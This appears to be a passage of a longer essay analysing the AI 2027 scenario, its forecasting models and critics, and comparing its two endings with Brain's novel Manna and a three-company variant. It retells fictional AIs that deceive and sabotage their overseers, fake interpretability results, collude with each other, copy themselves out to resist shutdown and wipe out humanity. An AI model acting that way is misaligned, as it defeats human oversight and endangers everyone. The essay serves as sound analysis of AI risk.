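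Forecasts that put the change many decades away have lost much of their support. A comment on the LessWrong copy of the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) quotes Alexander's retrospective on two influential models, by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson. Both predicted spending and the price of computing power well, but they assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate makes an algorithm 3.7 times as efficient and the second makes it 243 times as efficient. *AI 2027* is among the fast forecasts, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put measurable progress at roughly 65% of its pace, a rate at which one year of the scenario would take about eighteen months.

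Physical industry may need longer, and how long depends almost entirely on how fast machines can copy themselves. In the discussion under his 2021 story, Kokotajlo described a paper on dismantling Mercury, the job that Stross's machines begin in the 2040s. In the paper, as he remembered it, the mining equipment doubled every five years and the job took thirty. He estimated that the job would take about three years if the equipment doubled every six months, and six months if it doubled every month. Other readers disputed whether any of this was physically possible.

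There is a similar disagreement about growth on Earth. Kokotajlo complained to Collier that economists treat growth of 10% a year as a ceiling even in a world with superintelligence. An economy growing at that rate would take about 48 years to grow a hundredfold, which is close to the sixty-year story. He countered that growth has sped up before, and that grass and rabbits reproduce in weeks. Rabbits show that complicated things can be copied quickly, but not that anyone, human or AI, could do the same with chip factories, which he had expected too early.

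A timescale of years now seems best supported for AI to overtake people at mental work, and factories and mines might follow over a decade or more. Once AI does most of the research, the final stretch could still take only weeks or even days, but it would come after a long public build-up, with rivals close behind. The transition would probably take decades from here only if people deliberately slowed it down.

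Even if the transition takes years, though, many people won't necessarily have a say in it. In October 2025 Kokotajlo told the 80,000 Hours podcast that one to five companies might each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, so "basically 10 minds" would decide almost everything. A three-year story about that world could have as few characters as the ten-day one.

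## AI 2027, its method and its plot (2025)

*AI 2027* tells a story spanning three years, in which a small circle at one company and in two governments makes nearly every important decision. The AI Futures Project published it on 3 April 2025. Lifland explained the motive in episode 50 (2026) of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. Many people talked about AI taking over, but he thought hardly anyone had worked out what that would look like from beginning to end.

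### Written forwards, then thrown away

Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again, "many times" according to the foreword. They weren't aiming for any particular outcome. Things go badly in the first ending, so they added a more hopeful one that starts from roughly the same situation.

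Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined in the middle of the year, Romeo Dean worked part-time on computing power and security, and Alexander rewrote several drafts. More than 100 people commented. The team also ran about 25 *tabletop exercises*, role-playing sessions in which people act as governments, companies or AIs to see how a situation might develop. These exercises are useful to a writer because the person playing China, for example, will object if the story has China doing nothing.

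Choosing the most likely event at every step can leave a scenario with too few unlikely events. Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who goes month by month will leave it out every time, although the chance of at least one such event over three years is about two in three. Lifland thought the team had probably included too few extraordinary events.

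*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a single-author critique in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the same complaint more sharply. It compared the method to the planning fallacy, the habit of scheduling a project as if nothing will go wrong. A war or a strict new law can delay AI by more than a lucky discovery can hasten it, so a story without surprises will tend to predict AI too early. But any particular war Lifland included would probably not happen, and critics would then hold it against him.

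Five research supplements accompany the story, on computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. The computing power calculations mostly came before the story, and the team copied the figures into the scenario. For the AIs' goals, the team listed the possibilities and picked one, to which Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. They finished the timelines and takeoff forecasts late, when moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting. Those two supplements mostly explain the team's reasoning and had only a modest effect on the plot.

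### OpenBrain's three years

The story opens in mid-2025 with AI assistants that can order a burrito but often get it wrong. OpenBrain, which stands in for whichever American company is ahead, builds the largest data centres in the world and concentrates on AIs that can speed up AI research. Its rivals are three to nine months behind. By early 2026, a model called Agent-1 helps the company find better training methods 50% faster than it could without AI.

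China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI. In mid-2026 its leader starts merging the country's best researchers into one group, led by a fictional company called DeepCent, and sends most new chips to a single site at a nuclear power plant. The group still lags, so Chinese intelligence plans to steal OpenBrain's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. The spies expect only one chance, so they wait for something better than Agent-1. In February 2027 they copy Agent-2 in under two hours. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

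OpenBrain makes two breakthroughs in March. One lets a model keep its reasoning as long lists of numbers instead of written text. The lists might hold more than 1,000 times as much information as text, but people can't read them. *AI 2027* says that if the first AIs to automate research still reason in mostly honest English, the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic", because people could notice misalignment much more easily.

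The other breakthrough is a training loop. OpenBrain uses a lot of computing power to get better answers than the model would normally give, for instance by running many copies and keeping the best attempt. It then trains a new model to produce those answers directly, and repeats the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned Go, a game with a clear winner, in a similar way. In the story, models can judge work well enough that the loop also improves them at tasks with no simple test of success.

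The result is Agent-3, a better programmer than any human. By June most of OpenBrain's human researchers have nothing useful to add. The best still propose experiments, but the AIs often reply that they tried the idea three weeks ago. In July the company releases a cheaper version to the public and announces that it has achieved *AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most mental work as well as people). In August the White House draws up plans to seize rival companies' data centres and attack China's, while Chinese proposals for an arms control treaty fail.

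Agent-4 arrives in September and is better than any person at AI research. It is also misaligned and quietly undermines its makers' attempts to control its successor. OpenBrain's safety researchers find several warning signs, each of which could have an innocent explanation. They ask the company to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. Managers hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind.

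In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, who hear arguments for stopping all use of Agent-4 and for continuing with closer monitoring. Their vote is the *branch point*, where the scenario splits into its two endings.

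Critics soon disputed the scenario's depiction of a single company with a clear lead. The MIRI critique called it "very wrong", since researchers change employers and talk at parties, and no laboratory keeps an idea to itself for long. Lifland largely agrees. OpenAI seemed to be ahead when he began writing, and by the time the gap had narrowed, too much of the plot depended on one company being ahead. He thinks several close rivals might distrust one another and race harder, but it would be harder for any one of them to gather power.

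### A year of research in a week

The forecasters measure AI's contribution with the *progress multiplier*, which is how many times faster AI research moves with AI help than without. A multiplier of 1.5 means OpenBrain gets through a week and a half of research in one week. The figure includes the time spent waiting for experiments to run.

| Date in the story | Progress multiplier | What OpenBrain achieves in a month |
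|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | six weeks of normal research |
| January 2027 | 3 | three months |
| March 2027 | 4 | four months |
| June 2027 | 10 | ten months |
| August 2027 | 25 | about two years |
| September 2027 | 50 | about four years |

The multiplier applies only to progress in algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into ability. Better algorithms account for about half of normal AI progress, and using more chips accounts for the other half. In the story, the supply of chips keeps growing at its usual speed, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up only the algorithmic half and makes AI as a whole improve about five times as fast.

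A high multiplier also can't last. Suppose human researchers would halve the cost of training a model like GPT-4 every year. With a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days. But if people would have reached physical limits after five to ten years, the AIs would reach them after 18.25 to 36.5 days. Training would then cost between a thirty-second and about a thousandth of what it did before, and it would stop getting cheaper. To know how far AI would get, a forecaster also needs to know how much progress is left.

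In March 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at thirty times normal speed. That is comparable to 1.5 million top programmers, yet research goes only four times as fast because AI 2027 allows for bottlenecks. The copies can code any experiment almost at once, but they still have to wait for chips to run it on, and somebody has to judge which experiments are worth running.

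The MIRI critic wanted the progress multiplier to become a standard concept but thought 4 was slightly too high for that month, because bottlenecks would slow progress more than in the scenario. The critic expected another bottleneck by September, because AI workers would need more and more computing power to combine their results, much as a growing company needs more managers. Kokotajlo's usual answer, as Alexander summarised it on Astral Codex Ten, is that his model already includes the bottlenecks and would show even faster progress without them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks he forgot the bottlenecks, but it doesn't show that he gave them enough weight.

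Lifland has since built a new model, in which even unlimited programming labour would speed up research only about fifteenfold. Any further speedup has to come from more chips or better *research taste*, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. A very fast takeoff therefore depends on AIs acquiring this skill, which OpenBrain finds hard to train in the story.

### Four milestones

*AI 2027* divides takeoff into three steps between four milestones:

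- **March 2027:** a superhuman coder, which does the best programmers' work faster and more cheaply
- **August 2027:** a superhuman AI researcher, which can also do the rest of AI research
- **November 2027:** a superintelligent AI researcher, far better at the job than any person
- **December 2027:** superintelligence

These dates are from the story's darker ending. To estimate the length of each step, the team asked how long human researchers would need on their own, then divided by the multiplier. In Lifland's example, a step that would take people three years takes about seven months with a multiplier of five.

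The team drew on surveys for the multipliers. For example, they asked AI researchers how much their work would slow down with a tenth of the computing power for experiments. Their estimates of how long people would take to improve a superhuman coder without its help were rougher, because nobody has seen this done. Kokotajlo supplied some guesses, and Lifland extended them to further milestones. The team also assumed that OpenBrain would get no more chips during takeoff, which would make their predicted takeoff too slow if everything else were right. They thought the whole takeoff could plausibly go about five times faster or slower than in the story.

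AI 2027 treats its chapters up to the end of 2026 as much more reliable than its later ones, because the earlier chapters extrapolate straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. By October 2027 the scenario relies on guesses about the plans of an AI smarter than its writers, which the paper compares to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

### Why 2027

The title uses 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median estimate for AGI when the project began. By publication his median had moved to 2028, but the team kept the earlier date because he still considered it the most likely year and because changing it, Alexander admitted, "would be annoying". Alexander's median was later, and he suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

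Readers still took the title as a deadline, so on 22 November 2025 the team added its note distinguishing the most likely year from their later medians. The median can be later than the most likely year because AI could arrive decades after that year but can't arrive before today. Forecasts on two public prediction sites showed the same pattern when the MIRI critique appeared, peaking around the end of 2027 with a median in 2031. In the interview AXRP published in August 2026, Lifland said Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2030, with about a 20% chance by the end of 2027. Lifland's own median was 2035, though he was thinking of moving it forward a year.

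AI 2027's forecast of when a superhuman coder will arrive starts from work by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR defines an AI's *time horizon* as the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In early 2025, the longest tasks that AI could do with 80% reliability took people about 15 minutes. METR found that time horizons had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and faster after that.

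The forecasters started with a doubling time of 4.5 months and gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, the second doubling takes 4.05 months and the third about 3.6. If the doubling time stayed at 4.5 months, ten doublings would take 45 months and bring the horizon to 256 hours, or a little over six working weeks. With the shrinking doubling time, infinitely many doublings would fit into the same 45 months.

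### An infinite curve

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) is the most thorough attack on this calculation. Titotal, a computational physicist, went through the team's code and objected mainly to that curve. It reaches infinity on a date that depends only on the first doubling time and the 10%. A forecaster could start with an AI that manages a nanosecond of work, require one that manages a trillion years, and still get a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. The team had also given no reason for choosing exactly 10%.

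The team's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, posted in December 2025, argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. An AI with a nanosecond horizon would then start much further back on the same curve. This answers the nanosecond objection, but the team also admitted that their thinking about the curve had been underdeveloped when they published the forecast.

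They still defend its general shape. An AI that beats the best human at every task would succeed no matter how long the task takes people, so its time horizon would be infinite. If AI reaches that level after a finite amount of progress, the time horizon must start doubling faster at some point. Lifland adds that going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks, because anyone who can manage a century-long project already knows how to plan and recover from mistakes.

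titotal has the opposite intuition about work. An amateur with tutorials can get through a week-long programming job, but a year-long one needs somebody with years of experience, and AI has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. Nobody has good data on this yet. Even if Lifland is right that the curve must eventually turn upwards, that doesn't tell anyone when. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, asked whether somebody with different intuitions could fit the same past data and get 2045. Lifland called this "an unavoidable problem" until forecasters agree on a better trend to extend.

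titotal made the point with two curves that fit METR's data almost equally well. One reaches infinity by 2030, and the other gives AI a time horizon of only a few months at that date. The *Response to titotal's critique* accepted this and praised the section. Lifland has nevertheless become more confident that the doublings will speed up, and now gives that about 90%, compared with 45% in the original model.

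His dates moved later anyway, because critics had found mistakes elsewhere in the model. One mistake concerned how quickly AI starts to speed up research. The model's research speed multiplier rose from 1.1 in 2025 to 8.5 with a superhuman coder, and the code set the halfway value at their geometric mean, 3.06. Lifland had meant to average only the part above 1, which is what AI adds. The geometric mean of 0.1 and 7.5 is about 0.87, so the halfway multiplier should have been about 1.87. When extended to earlier years, the faulty calculation also implied that the AI tools of a few years before had slowed research.

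Correcting the mistakes titotal found delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. Together with fixes prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the team's own, these corrections moved the median in the simpler of the team's two models from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team paid each critic $500 and said corrections like these are normal in a young field.

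They are normal, and 30% is still a large chance of something so important. But a delay of more than two years matters in a forecast named after a year. The correction did little damage to the plot because the plot had never depended much on the model. For the same reason, the model gave the plot less support than many readers supposed. The website added to this misunderstanding by showing a curve through METR's data that the model had not produced. In December 2025 the team added a curve that did come from the model.

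titotal also argued that people shouldn't base life decisions on models with so little behind them. Lifland replied that they can't avoid the question. Someone choosing whether to start law school is betting on how long human lawyers will be needed, whether or not they put a number on it. He would rather make that bet with a flawed model than with intuition alone. That seems right for a model whose flaws the reader knows about. It's less clear for one that still contains undiscovered bugs, since its precise dates can make a guess feel like a measurement.

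### Does research get harder faster than AI gets better?

A more basic mistake in the timeline model concerned diminishing returns. The team had assumed that an AI that doubles the speed of research also doubles the speed of progress, but each new improvement takes more work as researchers use up the easy ones. Lifland now gives the extreme case of an AI that makes research a million times faster in a field that has almost reached its limits. That AI would make very little progress, although it would transform the field if it were sent back to today. The scenario's explanation of the multiplier, with its 18 to 37 days, had already included diminishing returns, but the timeline model left them out.

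Lifland's newer model compares how much more research each improvement in AI software requires with how much more productive it makes the AIs as researchers. Suppose the next tenfold improvement requires 100 times as much accumulated research as the last one did. If the last improvement made the AIs 1,000 times more productive, the next one takes about a tenth of the time, and the one after that a hundredth. If it made them only ten times more productive, the next improvement takes ten times as long, and the explosion dies out unless more chips arrive. Lifland estimates the first quantity from the history of AI since the early 2010s. The second is much less certain because it depends partly on surveys about how much better the top researchers at AI companies are than the typical ones.

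Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the scenario's larger picture. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published the same month as *AI 2027*, they compare AI to electricity. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them. A model can gain an ability overnight, but hospitals and courts still have to find a use for it, learn when to trust it and change their rules. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays in AI research itself, since many improvements depend on seeing how a product performs in real use.

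The *AI 2027* team replied that people have taken up AI unusually fast, often without waiting for their employers' permission. In the scenario, the important changes from March to December 2027 also happen inside one company that runs its own data centres, writes its own software and badly wants to go faster, so superintelligence can arrive before hospitals and courts change. Slow adoption is therefore a stronger objection to the robot factories the scenario puts in 2028 than to the takeoff before them.

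The essay's argument about research is harder to answer. The research loop can run as fast as the chips allow only if AIs can learn most of what they need from experiments in a data centre, rather than from months of real use. Later in 2025, members of the two groups wrote a joint article agreeing that AI so far is a normal technology and that an AI able to do nearly everything people do would not be. They still disagreed about how soon anyone might build one.

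Lifland's current forecast is compatible with both views. His median estimate for the time from fully automated coding to superintelligence is two years, compared with nine months in the story, and he gives about a 20% chance that it takes more than ten years. A takeoff that slow would give hospitals and courts time to make much of the adjustment that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

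## Dark and hopeful endings in Manna and AI 2027

Hospitals and courts have no such time in *AI 2027*. When the Oversight Committee meets in October 2027, superintelligence is about two months away, and the committee's vote determines which of two endings follows. In one, AI has killed everyone by the end of 2030, while in the other, people are starting to settle the solar system by then.

Brain also wrote a dark outcome and a hopeful one, and gave *Manna* the subtitle "Two Views of Humanity's Future". But in his story both outcomes exist in the same world at the same time. Jacob lives in the American dormitories and then flies to the Australia Project, so he can compare the two. Nobody in *AI 2027* could know what the other ending was like, because only one of them happens.

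### Same robots, different owners

In Brain's *Manna*, Jacob and his roommate Burt are arguing beside a river on the evening the visitors arrive. Jacob insists there has to be a way out of the dormitories. Burt laughs and answers, "You can't redesign society. No one can." Jacob argues that robots now do all the work, so everyone could be on permanent holiday instead of on welfare. But when Burt asks what kind of society he would create, Jacob has no idea.

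In *Manna*, Linda says that a small group of people own America's land, resources and robots, so everyone else is at their mercy. Brain makes ownership the difference between the two countries. American robots can build a dormitory in a week, and Australian ones presumably could too, but they belong to a company in which every citizen holds one share.

In Brain's account of life afterwards, nobody advertises, because the robots don't care which shirt people choose. Anyone with an idea for a restaurant can submit it, and the robots simulate it, ask 1,000 people whether they are interested, and open one if any of them are. Scientists get a large share of the resources and work on whatever they like. Jacob thinks envy has mostly disappeared, since nobody has more than anybody else. The American half of the pair has no real ending and stops when Jacob gets on the plane.

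### Six to four for carrying on

In *AI 2027*'s race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain edits its written principles and does some quick retraining, which removes the warning signs but not the misalignment. About ten human safety researchers, with help from an older AI they can't fully trust, try to supervise 300,000 copies of Agent-4 that think at sixty times human speed.

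Agent-4 has to design its own successor, so it faces the same problem its makers had of giving a new mind the right goals. It isn't sure what its own goals are. It puts the question off by building Agent-5 with a single aim, to make the world safe for Agent-4.

Agent-5 then works to earn trust. It builds a tool for reading an AI's thoughts that gives correct results in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. China, now three months behind and frightened, offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that they shouldn't stop when they are winning, and he agrees. By the end of 2027, senior officials talk to Agent-5 for hours every day, and people have probably lost their last chance to take back control.

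For the next two and a half years, almost everything seems to go well. People who warned about AI become a joke. The Chinese AI is also misaligned, and it and Agent-5 secretly agree to support each other against the humans. Each AI tells its own country's generals that the other side is building terrible weapons. The arms race that follows gives the AIs factories, which are producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028.

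In 2029 America and China make peace and agree to replace both their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both countries flourish. The treaty is a sham, because Consensus-1 is actually a compromise between the goals of the two misaligned AIs. Meanwhile most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, and people who have stopped working live on a luxurious basic income.

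By early 2030 the robots have run out of room. Consensus-1 builds around people for about three months, then decides they are in the way. It releases a dozen biological weapons that spread without symptoms until a chemical spray triggers them. Most people die within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies. The scenario includes a grim footnote about whether people stored this way count as killed.

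In AI 2027's dark ending, data centres, laboratories and particle colliders cover the Earth by 2035. Creatures bred to resemble humans about as much as corgis resemble wolves sit in office-like rooms, where they read about the latest research and excitedly approve of it. Agent-4 keeps them because its training rewarded it for research that impressed its evaluators, and these creatures are always impressed.

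### Six to four for slowing down

The slowdown ending also starts with a 6–4 vote, but in favor of slowing down, so as few as two of the ten members voted differently. OpenBrain leaves Agent-4 running at first but cuts off the memory that its copies share. The half a million copies now have to write to each other in English, so weaker AIs can read every message.

OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside experts. They isolate frozen versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each one the same questions about its research. Agent-4 has told many lies, and the versions contradict one another because they can't help each other keep those lies up. The researchers work out that Agent-4 had mostly learned how to read an AI's goals from its internal workings, and was hiding this so that it could make the next system loyal to itself. OpenBrain then turns it off.

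The replacement comes in stages:

1. Safer-1 does its reasoning in written English. It multiplies the speed of AI research by 20, where Agent-4 managed 70, and it is still misaligned, but people can read its plans.
2. The researchers train many such models, read their thoughts to see where the goals went wrong, change the training and try again. Safer-2, ready by January 2028, has the goals they intended.
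3. Safer-3 uses a more powerful design that people can't read, but Safer-2 can check it for them.
4. Safer-4, which Safer-3 designs, is superintelligent and arrives in April 2028.

The slowdown therefore delays superintelligence by about four months. In April some of the safety researchers beg for more time, because AIs wrote most of the evidence that Safer-4 is safe. OpenBrain carries on because its Chinese rival is close behind, the same argument that was outvoted in October.

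The later deal with China is stranger. In July 2028 the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, secretly tells Safer-4 that it doesn't care about China and would like to betray it. The two AIs divide the resources of space, with most going to Safer-4 and its American masters. They also write a decoy treaty for the public and design another AI, Consensus-1, to enforce both agreements. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy.

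In the hopeful ending of AI 2027, there is fusion power by 2029, cities are clean and safe, and even poor countries have escaped poverty. Wealth inequality grows enormously, though everybody has enough. The government mostly leaves people to decide what to do without work. Some choose shopping, while others turn to religion or a simpler life, much as Jacob does with his clay pots in Manna. An AI adviser on everyone's phone answers honestly "except on certain topics".

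Around 2030, crowds in China protest for democracy, and the government's own AIs sabotage its attempts to stop them. Drones help carry out a bloodless coup, and elections follow. Countries join a world government called the United Nations, which America controls. In the closing scene, people leave to settle other worlds. Meanwhile, AIs thinking thousands of times faster than humans consider the meaning of existence and shape the values they will take to the stars, so even in this ending humans don't seem to make many of the decisions.

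### Which ending am I in?

An ordinary citizen would have trouble telling the two endings of AI 2027 apart before mid-2030. The paragraph about people losing their jobs is almost the same in both, with one AI's name swapped for the other's.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Job losses | AIs in government handle them so well that people are happy to be replaced | the same |
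| US–China treaty | 2029, enforced by Consensus-1 | 2028, enforced by Consensus-1 |
| Whom the AIs deceive | both governments and the public | the Chinese government and the public |
| 2030 | extinction | a world government and the first settlers |

The resemblance fits Kokotajlo and his colleagues' argument, since it means that good news in 2029 would not be evidence that anyone had solved the problem in 2027. A reader would also infer from it that most people can no longer change the outcome by the time they have any personal experience of superhuman AI.

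*AI 2027* leaves the choice between its two endings mostly to a committee of ten people, but it gives the public a small part. In the slowdown ending, the committee acts partly under "immense public pressure". But the leaked memo, the protests and the angry members of Congress all come before the split, so the same pressure exists in the race ending and fails to slow the committee down. The plot doesn't explain why two members vote differently in the two endings. A reader could reasonably conclude that a whistleblower or a protester might tip a close vote but can't count on doing so.

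*Manna* is less encouraging. On the contents page, Brain asks which vision of the future society will choose, but American society never chooses in the story. Eric Renson starts a company, the Australians decide to join it, and Jacob gets out because of his father's shares. Burt's claim that nobody can redesign society holds for the United States but not for Australia. The lesson is that readers should act while they still have wages and votes, before the robots arrive, as Brain urges in his essays.

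### How much luck?

Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the race ending first. They wrote the hopeful ending differently, starting from the same moment in October 2027, with the same misaligned AI and the same few people in charge, and asking what would most likely leave humans in control. This method is closer to Robinson's, because they chose the outcome before working out how to reach it. They never thought the two endings were equally likely, even though the endings look like equal alternatives.

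The critic in MIRI's series called the race ending the only realistic one and said the other contained "wildly optimistic miracles". The first is that Agent-4 lets people switch it off. The critic argued that an AI that capable would foresee the committee's vote, partly because it would have read *AI 2027*. It would then copy itself out of the data centre beforehand and arrange for something bad to happen if anyone shut it down.

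The critic also argued that national leaders are used to managing people, so they would probably ask for better oversight of the AI they had when they needed a different kind of mind. If one country went back to a weaker model, the other would overtake it, and if both did, enthusiasts would take the stronger models abroad. Nor did the critic believe that an American election would stay so calm with this much at stake.

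The most technical doubt is whether Safer-2's goals are as good as its written reasoning suggests. OpenBrain sensibly avoids rewarding its models for thoughts that look nice, but its researchers still discard each model whose thoughts look bad and keep trying until one looks good. A model with good goals would pass this test, but so would one that had learned to keep its bad goals out of its written reasoning. The more attempts the researchers make, the more likely they are to find a model that hides its goals.

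Suppose that six things have to go right after the vote, and that each has a 70% chance of doing so if the earlier ones did. The chance of all six is then about 12%. A story can therefore seem reasonable at each step and still depend on a lot of luck. These numbers are invented, and other routes might lead to an equally good result, so the calculation doesn't show that a good future is unlikely.

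*AI 2027* concedes most of this in its appendices. It describes the slowdown ending as a way to "muddle through" with luck, rude awakenings and good people winning power struggles, and admits that the ending's technical assumptions are optimistic. Neither ending is a recommendation. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think voting to slow down was the better choice, but they disagree with many of the choices in both branches, and they left their own advice for later work, which became *AI 2040*. They also said that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be aiming for something like the slowdown ending, and asked both companies to explain in ten pages how they expected it to go.

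### Rule by a committee

The other objection to the hopeful ending of AI 2027 is that it offers little hope for democracy. After the vote, the President uses an emergency production law to close the advanced AI projects of five rival companies and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. A committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President, now controls the AIs, which gives it control of almost everything after April 2028.

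Some committee members daydream about taking over the world. They hold back partly because the other members can read everything they ask the AIs, and because secret loyalties are hard to hide in AIs whose reasoning people can read. The committee gives both parties equal access to AI during the 2028 election, out of principle and for fear of whistleblowers. But it also releases a public version of Safer-4 with secret instructions to make people feel better about AI, which probably helped the Vice President, whose government built it. When his opponent says that Congress should control the AIs, he replies that Congress is too slow, and voters mostly accept this.

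Kokotajlo and his colleagues raise the objection themselves in an appendix on who rules afterwards. They think the arrangement can't last, because people will eventually realise how much power the committee has and demand it back. If the members are divided, they can't turn all the AIs against Congress, so Congress might take control and later pass it to the public. But some members may simply want power, and others may have old crimes that a superintelligent investigator would uncover. The members would also have the best adviser in history on how to stage a coup without violence, or even without anyone noticing. Either outcome is plausible, and the members probably know by 2030 which one they are in.

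The hopeful ending therefore contains another branch point, and its main text leaves the outcome open. If the committee keeps its power, the result resembles Burt's America with more material comfort. The people who control the machines would not need anyone else, and the rest would live on an allowance that the committee could end at any time. *AI 2027* gives a weak reason for the allowance, which is that politicians with AI advisers become unusually generous.

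### A version with three companies

In January 2026, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* retold the story with two premises changed. OpenBrain has two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and Agent-4 fights back when people try to shut it down. Commenting on the new version, Kokotajlo admitted that in the original slowdown ending Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies".

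The rivalry forces companies to release powerful models early, and one model causes four deaths in a hospital after removing a safety check to make software run faster. The deaths alarm the public and the government months before anybody hears of Agent-4. Because there are several companies, there are also several kinds of AI. Elaris cares about its reputation for reliability and keeps its models' reasoning readable for longer, and its Elara-3 turns out to be aligned.

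Agent-4 expects trouble and lets Chinese spies steal a copy of itself, which allies with China's leading AI. The President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down, roughly the decision that saves humanity in the original, but by then the order has little effect. Agent-4 posts itself across the internet and writes to dozens of governments, telling them that America switched it off for refusing to serve American dominance. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, start using it.

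In December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre, and nuclear threats follow. The two misaligned AIs put their chance of a successful takeover at 10%, so they bargain with Elara-3. The Chinese AI gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and humanity keeps the Earth and the last quarter. To enforce the deal, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for several months while factories make chips that can run only Consensus-1.

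Humanity survives in the AI Futures Project's variant scenario, but it isn't clear how much the competition helped, because the scenario also makes two assumptions that favour a good result. Alignment is somewhat easier than in *AI 2027*, and the American government is somewhat more competent. Its author, Steven, was more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. The variant does show that the importance of the shutdown decision depended on the AI not resisting it.

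Steven was surprised that his ending was so close to the original slowdown ending after such a different middle. He had tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, and both ran into problems. He didn't know whether this reflected something about the world or a lack of imagination, since he had taken Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*.

### What a pair leaves out

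A good reason to write both a dark and a hopeful ending is that readers given only one may decide that nothing can be done, or that nothing needs to be done. The two endings of *AI 2027* are especially easy to compare because they share the same story up to October 2027. Those of *Manna* are harder to compare because Australia differs from America in its founder, rules and technology as well as in who owns the robots.

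But readers can easily mistake two endings for the only possible ones. The variant's ending, in which people keep a quarter of space, falls between the original two, and Kokotajlo thought the same events might instead have led to an outright American victory or a third world war. Steven said the peace deal could plausibly have collapsed into war, and that he let it hold largely because that was easier to model. Other writers probably do the same, so the messiest outcomes will tend to be missing from scenarios even when nobody considers them unlikely.

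Kokotajlo and his colleagues explored other branches while they were writing, and invited readers to add their own wherever the story first seemed to go wrong. The MIRI critic asked for a count of how their tabletop exercises had ended. This would show whether most games ended near one of the two published endings or somewhere in between. It wouldn't give the odds of any outcome, since the players are guessing at what governments and AIs would do.

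In his essays, Brain proposed giving everyone a stipend while private companies continue to own the robots. No country in *Manna* tries this, and it is the most obvious middle outcome missing from the novel.

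## Who tells the story

Jacob narrates *Manna*, so if America had paid him a stipend, readers would have learned how much it was and what it bought. *AI 2027* gives the nearest equivalent one sentence. In August 2027 the White House placates a worried public with job training and unemployment insurance, points to a booming stock market, and then concentrates on beating China. Readers never learn how large the payments are or whether a family could live on them.

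### Six per cent of the plot

Ordinary people appear at four main points before the two endings split:

- In late 2026, AIs can do everything that a computer science degree teaches. Junior programmers struggle to find work, people who can manage teams of AIs earn a fortune, and 10,000 protesters gather in Washington.
- In July 2027, companies almost stop hiring programmers. Only 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain, and one in ten considers an AI a close friend.
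- In August, the government offers its training and insurance.
- In October, the New York Times reports that Agent-4 may be out of control. A fifth of Americans now call AI the country's most important problem, and many members of Congress want to stop it.

These passages take up roughly 420 of about 7,500 words, or 6% of the shared plot. Including the explanatory boxes lowers the share to about 3%.

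OpenBrain also pays a large workforce that appears only briefly in the plot. In January 2027 it spends billions of dollars on people who record themselves doing long tasks, so that Agent-2 can learn from them. At $50 an hour, one billion dollars would pay 10,000 people for a year of full-time work, as many as joined the protest. A novelist might well have begun with one of these workers, who are training their replacements.

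Kokotajlo and his colleagues follow OpenBrain and two governments, so they can show events that almost nobody else in the story knows about. Only the team itself, the company's leaders, a few dozen American officials and many Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do. Britain's AI safety institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain takes "deployment" to mean release to outsiders, so the institute doesn't find out either. The company's best human researchers wake each morning to another week's worth of progress. Readers also see that each government is considering military action and has thought about a treaty. The public would learn about some of this from a newspaper in October.

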